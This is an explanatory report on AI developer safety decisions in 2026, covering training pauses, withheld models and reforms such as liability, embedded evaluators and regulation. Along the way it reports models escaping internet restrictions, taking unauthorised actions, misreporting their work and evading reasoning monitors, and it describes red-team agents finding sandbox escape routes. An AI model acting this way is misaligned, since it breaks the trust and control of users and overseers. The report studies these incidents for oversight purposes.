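Whoever signed the original acceptance should not be the only judge of the new evidence. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), by the psychologist Barry Staw, reports an experiment in which business students put more new money into a failed investment if they had chosen it themselves than if they had taken over someone else's choice. The *Columbia* board had a similar reason for taking the power to grant waivers away from the shuttle programme. At the invented developer, the chief executive signed the record of 3 March, so the new reviewer would have to be a director or someone who reports to the board.

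A review takes days, and some dangers develop faster, so staff also need authority to stop work before anyone has settled whether the risk is acceptable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in June 2026, weeks before the breach, on-call staff at OpenAI let a test continue after an alert. By August, OpenAI had reversed the burden of proof. When monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

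The next serious case showed that the new arrangement did not yet work reliably. On 20 September, a model in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. However, the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a person had acknowledged the alert, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The model had only looked for help with a search task, but a more dangerous model would have had just as long to act.

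### OpenAI's slowdown in August

AI developers made sacrifices to reduce risk several times in 2026. OpenAI's August slowdown was its first pause in development for safety reasons, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

In its account, OpenAI attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and Astra's possible Critical rating, but does not name the person who decided to slow down. Immediately after the breach, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each type of work before allowing it again. It also paused some training for two weeks and held its largest run for longer.

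OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The framework had committed the company to halt development of a Critical model, which explains the restrictions on Astra. But OpenAI also paused training on other models, which suggests that the breach prompted much of the rest of its response.

OpenAI's competitors were facing the same questions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the announcement came days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary.

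### Anthropic's delays

Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Several weeks before September means early or mid-August, so the pause may have been under way, or about to begin, when the company said it did not need one.

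Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for a new base model by more than a month, this time to make its weights and other intellectual property harder to steal. It disclosed the delay in the filing for its share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), and warned investors that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. This was probably a separate decision from the August pause, since its stated purpose was to prevent theft, not to respond to the models' behavior. Protecting the weights also protects the company's property, so a company acting only in its own interest might have done much of this anyway.

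A product delay earlier in the year was longer. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned to release Mythos in February 2026, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company postponed wide access by four months to build safeguards against misuse.

### The September pause

After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It explained that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the controls behind that safety case. A safety case is useful partly because the failure of any assumption in it can serve as a trigger for reopening the decision.

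OpenAI also decided that, before restarting, it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and test the system further by attacking it. For these tests, it had teams of AI agents try to escape. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these before resuming on 1 October, but abandoned training the model that had got out.

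OpenAI evidently counts the 11 days of the pause from the day of the incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the wider halt to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. If so, most of the affected work stopped for only about six days.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

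On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond what users authorised or given a false account of what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. It is not publicly known who made the decision. Under the company's framework, the decision would fall to the chief executive or a delegate.

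OpenAI treats the cancellation of GPT-6.1 as separate from the training halt, and GPT-6.1 was not the model that had reached the internet. GPT-6.1 did write better and give up less easily on hard tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* adds that OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model, which would save some of the work.

It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days later. By then it had expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened the isolation of training and tests, and restricted access to versions that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. The model itself had improved less clearly. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it as similar to the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was also better at evading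 monitoring of its reasoning.

Honest reporting to users was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed. GPT-6.2 may well have been much better than the withheld model, but it was worse in one respect than the version already on sale. Without a published bar, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem or accepted what remained of it. Comparing each model with the previous one also carries the danger Vaughan described. If each release is allowed to be slightly worse than the last in some way, a developer can end up far below its original standard without ever making a large exception.

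### Rule, incident or public pressure

| Decision | Immediate trigger | Length | Role of a rule set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August slowdown | A breach, and test results for Astra | Two weeks for some training; longer for the largest run | Required a halt for Astra, but not for other models |
| Anthropic's August pause | Two incidents | Several weeks | None made public |
| Anthropic's delayed base model | Concern about theft | More than a month | Unclear |
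| OpenAI's September pause | A model's access to the internet | 11 days at most | A written safety assumption had failed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results | Never released | An internal bar, not published |

Incidents prompted most of the pauses, and published rules clearly required only part of one pause. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra looks most like a company applying its own standard, because the model had harmed nobody and outsiders had never seen it, so they could not have complained about it.

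The influence of public pressure is harder to measure because it was present throughout. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents in the week OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June. Such pressure makes withholding a model more attractive, since a launch that goes wrong would do the company more harm than usual. The same kind of behaviour led to no pause in May and June, before the public knew about it. The difference by August was that the models had done real damage and the public knew about it.

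Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Publishing the conditions for a pause would also help a developer. If it had promised to stop when a model reached the internet without permission, its executives would not have to argue about each pause while a competitor kept training, and investors would know before buying shares that such pauses were likely.

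## Outside checks and proposed reforms

A company that profits from declining safeguards has little reason to adopt strict rules about declining them. Governments, courts and outside evaluators can change this, but the right reform depends on why the company declined. It may not have to pay for the harm, or it may expect that nobody outside will find out. The executives who decide may have nothing personally at stake, or they may fear losing customers to a rival. A reform that addresses one of these causes often does little about the others.

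### Making the company pay

The hypothetical developer bears 10% of the damage, and it would gain from buying the monitoring system only if it bore more than 40%. Strict liability would raise its share by making it pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Normally, victims must prove that the company was careless. If strict liability raised the developer's share to 50%, the $160 million system would save it $200 million in expected compensation, so it would buy the system.

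In 1998, the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) found that the affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they spent less on reducing pollution, not because they produced more.

A new European Union product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person will not have to prove carelessness but must still show that the product was defective. Businesses cannot use the directive to recover their own losses. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules.

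The main objection to relying on liability is that a company cannot pay more than it has. It can also move a dangerous business into a separate company. Shortly before DuPont lost its first major trial over PFOA, it did this with the unit that had used the chemical, although Shapira and Zingales do not claim that the lawsuits were its main reason.

Compulsory insurance partly answers the objection, because an insurer with enough money to pay claims will charge more to customers who take fewer precautions. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, examined underground fuel tanks in Michigan, where the state had used a public fund to pay for cleaning up leaks. After the state closed the fund and owners had to buy private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20%.

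Insurers know much less about AI than about fuel tanks. In late 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several US insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. No single insurer would cover a $100 billion disaster. The US nuclear industry deals with this by having each operator buy about $500 million of private cover and promise to contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion if any plant has a severe accident. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safeguards. However, US law caps the nuclear industry's liability, so the public could still bear most of the cost of the worst accidents.

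Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed another way to make developers pay for risking disasters too large for anyone to compensate. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should add punitive damages when a smaller incident shows that a developer was risking a much larger one. Suppose a model causes $50 million of damage, and one in a hundred such incidents would have become a $100 billion disaster. If the developer could pay at most $20 billion, $80 billion would go unpaid. A court would add 1% of that, or $800 million, in punitive damages.

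Nobody can measure the one-in-a-hundred figure well, and each side would hire experts to dispute it. Weil's proposal still seems better than current practice, which in effect sets the figure at zero. The more serious problem is that it would give companies a stronger reason to hide small incidents. Shapira and Zingales make the same objection to larger fines in general. DuPont, for example, responded to its growing legal risk by writing less down.

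### Interest that makes up for delay

DuPont gained a great deal by paying late, and interest on damages could remove that gain. The table shows a $100 million award paid 33 years after a company's decision, at the 9.8% rate that Shapira and Zingales use for DuPont.

| Interest added | Amount the company pays | Value at the time of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $4.6 million |
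| Simple, on the original sum only | $423 million | $19 million |
| Compound, on the sum and earlier interest | $2.19 billion | $100 million |

Only compound interest fully offsets the delay. According to Shapira and Zingales, most US courts award simple interest and most states cap the rate. In the DuPont cases, the victims could get interest only by showing that they had wanted to settle all along and the company had not. Lawyers therefore rarely fight for it. Shapira and Zingales want judges to award interest more readily, compound it, and consider using the company's own borrowing rate.

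They also estimate that if DuPont had paid after 23 years instead of 33, the penalties would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have been worth building at any probability of detection above 7.4%. For a 13-year delay, they give $746 million and 2.5%, but these figures don't fit the 9.8% interest rate used for the 23-year delay, which would give about $650 million and 2.9%.

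Interest on damages normally starts when the victim has a claim, which for a cancer may be decades after the exposure. Starting it on the date of the company's decision would deter more, since the company has had the use of the money since then. But it would also make the company pay for a distant harm as if it had happened immediately, which some judges would consider excessive. The company might also run out of money before the compounded bill came due, so Shapira and Zingales suggest that judges could restrict its dividends while a case is pending.

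For AI, this reform matters mainly for slow harms, since a developer might have to pay for a cyberattack within a few years.

### Outside evaluators with a desk inside

A company does not face liability for harm that nobody traces to it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access inside the company. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, in which six technology companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", so nobody can enforce it in court.

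The terms differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with offices, company computers and much the same tools as internal risk staff | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
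| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, and records of its training, tests and monitoring | Independent, subject to redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks; selected models, test results and researchers | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", with few details | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

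Anthropic's employees may talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, material covered by legal privilege, and the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company worries about leaks of design information because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but tries to share it when the matter is important enough. The team also may not share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

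So far only METR has these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

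OpenAI controls more of what its assessors learn. Apollo's team may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI can also ask an assessor to delay publication, according to its announcement.

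Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the assessments but concludes that they do not keep that promise, and notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. For known risks, this is the most important omission. An assessor who studies a training run may find that a model misbehaves, but will probably not learn whether safety staff proposed a fix that an executive refused. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

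### Does access change what the public learns?

METR's work at Anthropic before the embedded team arrived gives some evidence. METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Outsiders could not have discovered this from the report.

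Readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, though. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a fair reason, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same one. A second evaluator, chosen by a regulator, could read the redacted evidence and check whether it supports METR's conclusions.

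Short visits reveal less. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers got two days at OpenAI and later returned, for a total of six. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

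The companies also choose their evaluators. METR accepts no payment for this work, but developers give it free use of their models, and it depends on their goodwill for access. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

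Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't send its examiners away, and the regulator can order the bank to change. AI developers could come closer to the bank model without a new law by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign the evaluators.

### Paying insiders to report

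Employees usually learn that their company has declined a safeguard long before outsiders do. Shapira and Zingales propose letting insiders sue a polluter on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. The US False Claims Act already allows such suits when a company defrauds the government, and a successful whistleblower normally receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

Internal complaints work less well when a company profits from the problem, as DuPont did, than when it loses money, as with theft by an employee. DuPont employees who objected internally did not stop the pollution, and none of them went to the authorities. One later explained that he kept quiet because his family depended on his salary. At 3M, an employee did warn the regulator, which led the company to announce that it was withdrawing the chemical. The farmers' lawyer heard of PFOA through that announcement.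 Shapira and Zingales believe that some DuPont employee would have come forward for a reward of tens of millions of dollars.

Research on fraud provides some evidence for this. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the large frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and such suits are common, compared with 14% in other industries. Zingales co-wrote both studies, and healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, but the gap is large.

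The regulator could instead act on tips and pay for the useful ones, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. Shapira and Zingales prefer lawsuits where the regulator may be too close to the industry, because an insider can pursue a lawsuit without waiting for the regulator to act. Regulators were slow to act against DuPont even after the victims' lawyer sent them the evidence.

Whistleblower rewards would face two difficulties in AI. First, an insider can sue only if the company broke a law, and choosing not to adopt a safeguard is often legal. Second, the penalty has to be large, because the whistleblower receives only a share of it. California's maximum fine for breaking SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower's share would be at most $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year. A 15% share of a $300 million European fine would be $45 million, but the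 EU's AI Act offers no reward. Rewards would fit AI best if Congress first required developers to follow their own published limits and set penalties in proportion to what a company saved by breaking them.

Companies would object that rewards encourage weak claims and the theft of secrets. The False Claims Act deals with both problems fairly well. The suit stays secret at first while the government examines it, the government can ask a judge to dismiss it, and a whistleblower who loses gets nothing.

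### Subpoenas

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents without waiting for a whistleblower. CBS News reported that in mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, as part of an inquiry it had begun that summer. The FTC reportedly asked for records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

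The FTC's power over "unfair" practices is well suited to cases where a company has declined a safeguard. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. The agency would have to weigh the whole injury to consumers, including any part the company does not pay for, against the benefits. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair practices, but it can obtain an order and fine the company for breaking it later.

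States can also sue. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a case against OpenAI that cites 80 incidents as evidence of "loss of control" and a company culture that puts growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but the case could bring out internal documents like those that revealed what DuPont knew.

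### Making individuals answerable

The executives who made DuPont's 1984 decision faced no penalty for it. By the time the story became public, 19 of the 29 people on the board that year had died or retired, according to Shapira and Zingales.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime tries to hold individual senior bankers accountable for failures in their areas. It took effect in March 2016, after few senior bankers had faced penalties for the financial crisis. Regulators must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. If General Motors had worked under such a regime, one person's statement would probably have covered the ignition switch.

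The case of TSB, a British bank, resembles an AI launch. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system that was not ready, and many people lost access to their money. In 2023, regulators fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for relying on the supplier's assurances that the system was ready without doing enough to check them.

Evidence of wider effects is weaker. In the Bank of England's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95% of the companies surveyed reported a positive effect on how individuals behaved. But the Bank regulates these companies, so they may have told it what it wanted to hear, and the survey had no comparison group. Regulators have penalised very few senior managers, so the threat of a fine may matter less than the written statement. Banks complain about the paperwork, and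 in 2025 the British government set out to halve the burden.

Deferred pay gives executives a further stake. British banks must hold back part of a senior manager's bonus for several years and can cancel it if problems emerge. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that after Britain introduced its pay rules, its banks contributed less to the risk of a wider financial crisis, though more of their chief executives left. Other rules changed at about the same time, so the pay rules may not explain the whole change. Long deferrals may also backfire. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022), a theoretical study, shows that moderate requirements can make managers more careful but that very strict ones make them less careful, because banks adjust the rest of the contract.

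Deferred bonuses would have to be large at an AI developer, where executives often own valuable shares. Suppose the chief executive of the invented developer owns 1% of it. Buying the monitoring system leaves the company $120 million worse off on average, which costs the chief executive $1.2 million. Because the system cuts the chance of an incident by four percentage points, the executive gains from buying it only if the bonus lost after an incident would exceed $30 million. Deferral also works only for harms that appear before the bonus is paid. A few years would cover most cyberattacks, but DuPont's largest settlement came 33 years after the meeting.

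### Rules that bind every developer

A rule that applies to all developers removes the fear of losing business to a careless rival. In the earlier example with two competitors, such a rule cut each company's cost from $160 million to $20 million. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) tested the claim, often made by companies, that regulation destroys jobs and sales. It compared 409 California workplaces chosen at random for safety inspections with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection, with no detectable effect on sales, jobs or company survival. Inspectors of AI models would agree much less than workplace inspectors about what to look for.

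The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through experts, and require safeguards. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, and fine a developer that refuses access. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission's powers are only four months old, so it is too early to judge how firmly it will use them.

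These powers mainly apply once a developer puts a model on the European market. They would not usually cover a model that an American company uses only internally in the United States. This gap could grow if companies keep future frontier models for internal use only, an option that Mills reports is under debate at OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would forbid developers to deploy an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. It does not specify how safe a tested model has to be.

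In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to make frontier developers test for catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and disclose what they find. It then circulated a draft bill in Congress, and *Politico* published it in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was too imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

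Many cases would depend on the word "imminent." A government lawyer could hardly call an incident imminent if it had a 5% chance of happening within a year, even if the expected harm were $500 million and a known safeguard would prevent most of it. A better test would let the government block a launch when a developer has declined a safeguard that costs much less than the harm it would prevent. The argument for requiring a court's approval is stronger, since officials could otherwise use the power against companies they disliked.

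Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses and may favour stricter rules, but Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*).

### Limits that developers agree among themselves

Two leading developers have proposed limits for the whole industry. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up, with embedded evaluators as a first step. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business supported this, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At the time, Anthropic was improving its own models faster than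 ever. The proposal could still be sincere, because a company that fears its rivals may want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a more definite rule on 22 November. Developers would agree on a level of capability and not go beyond it until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. He would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he expects AI to drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these may outpace improvements in monitoring.

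The proposal gives no figure for the first limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that it also doesn't specify what safety milestone developers would have to reach or who would verify it, although Pachocki mentions a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Perplexity may also miss the most worrying abilities, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Pachocki allows for this by including "other measurements". A shared number would still be useful, because a developer could not easily redefine it just before a launch.

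An agreement of this kind might break competition law, which forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. Good intentions are not a defence in the United States. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, despite the association's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. There is good reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals, because some have limited mitigation itself. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

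Developers can jointly ask Congress to impose the limit, since the law protects companies that petition the government together. A limit set by law would also bind developers that never wanted to agree. Congress could instead exempt a narrow safety agreement from antitrust law, and the Defense Production Act already gives companies some protection for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. Until a legal limit or a protected agreement is in place, the safest course is probably to share test methods and incident reports, but not launch dates or plans to delay.

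| Reform | Cause it addresses | Main weakness | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Company does not bear the harm | Company may be unable to pay | Partly in force in the EU from 9 December; US bill pending |
| Compulsory insurance | Company does not bear the harm | Insurers cannot yet price AI risks | Proposal |
| Compound interest on damages | Company does not bear the harm, because it pays late | Adds little when harm appears quickly | Proposal |
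| Embedded assessors | Outsiders do not know | Companies choose the assessors and can redact | Voluntary at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Lawsuits by insiders for a share of the penalty | Outsiders do not know | Needs a broken law and a large fine | Fraud against the US government only |
| FTC inquiries | Outsiders do not know | Usually no fine for a first violation | Under way |
| Senior managers regime | Deciders are not personally answerable | Few penalties so far | British finance only |
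| Deferred pay | Deciders are not personally answerable | Too short for slow harms | Required at British banks |
| EU powers over models | Rivals would gain | Mostly miss internal use | In force since August |
| US power to block a model | Rivals would gain | Depends on how much the government must prove | Bills and drafts |
| Agreed limits on development | Rivals would gain | Competition law; nobody to verify them | Proposals by Amodei and Pachocki |
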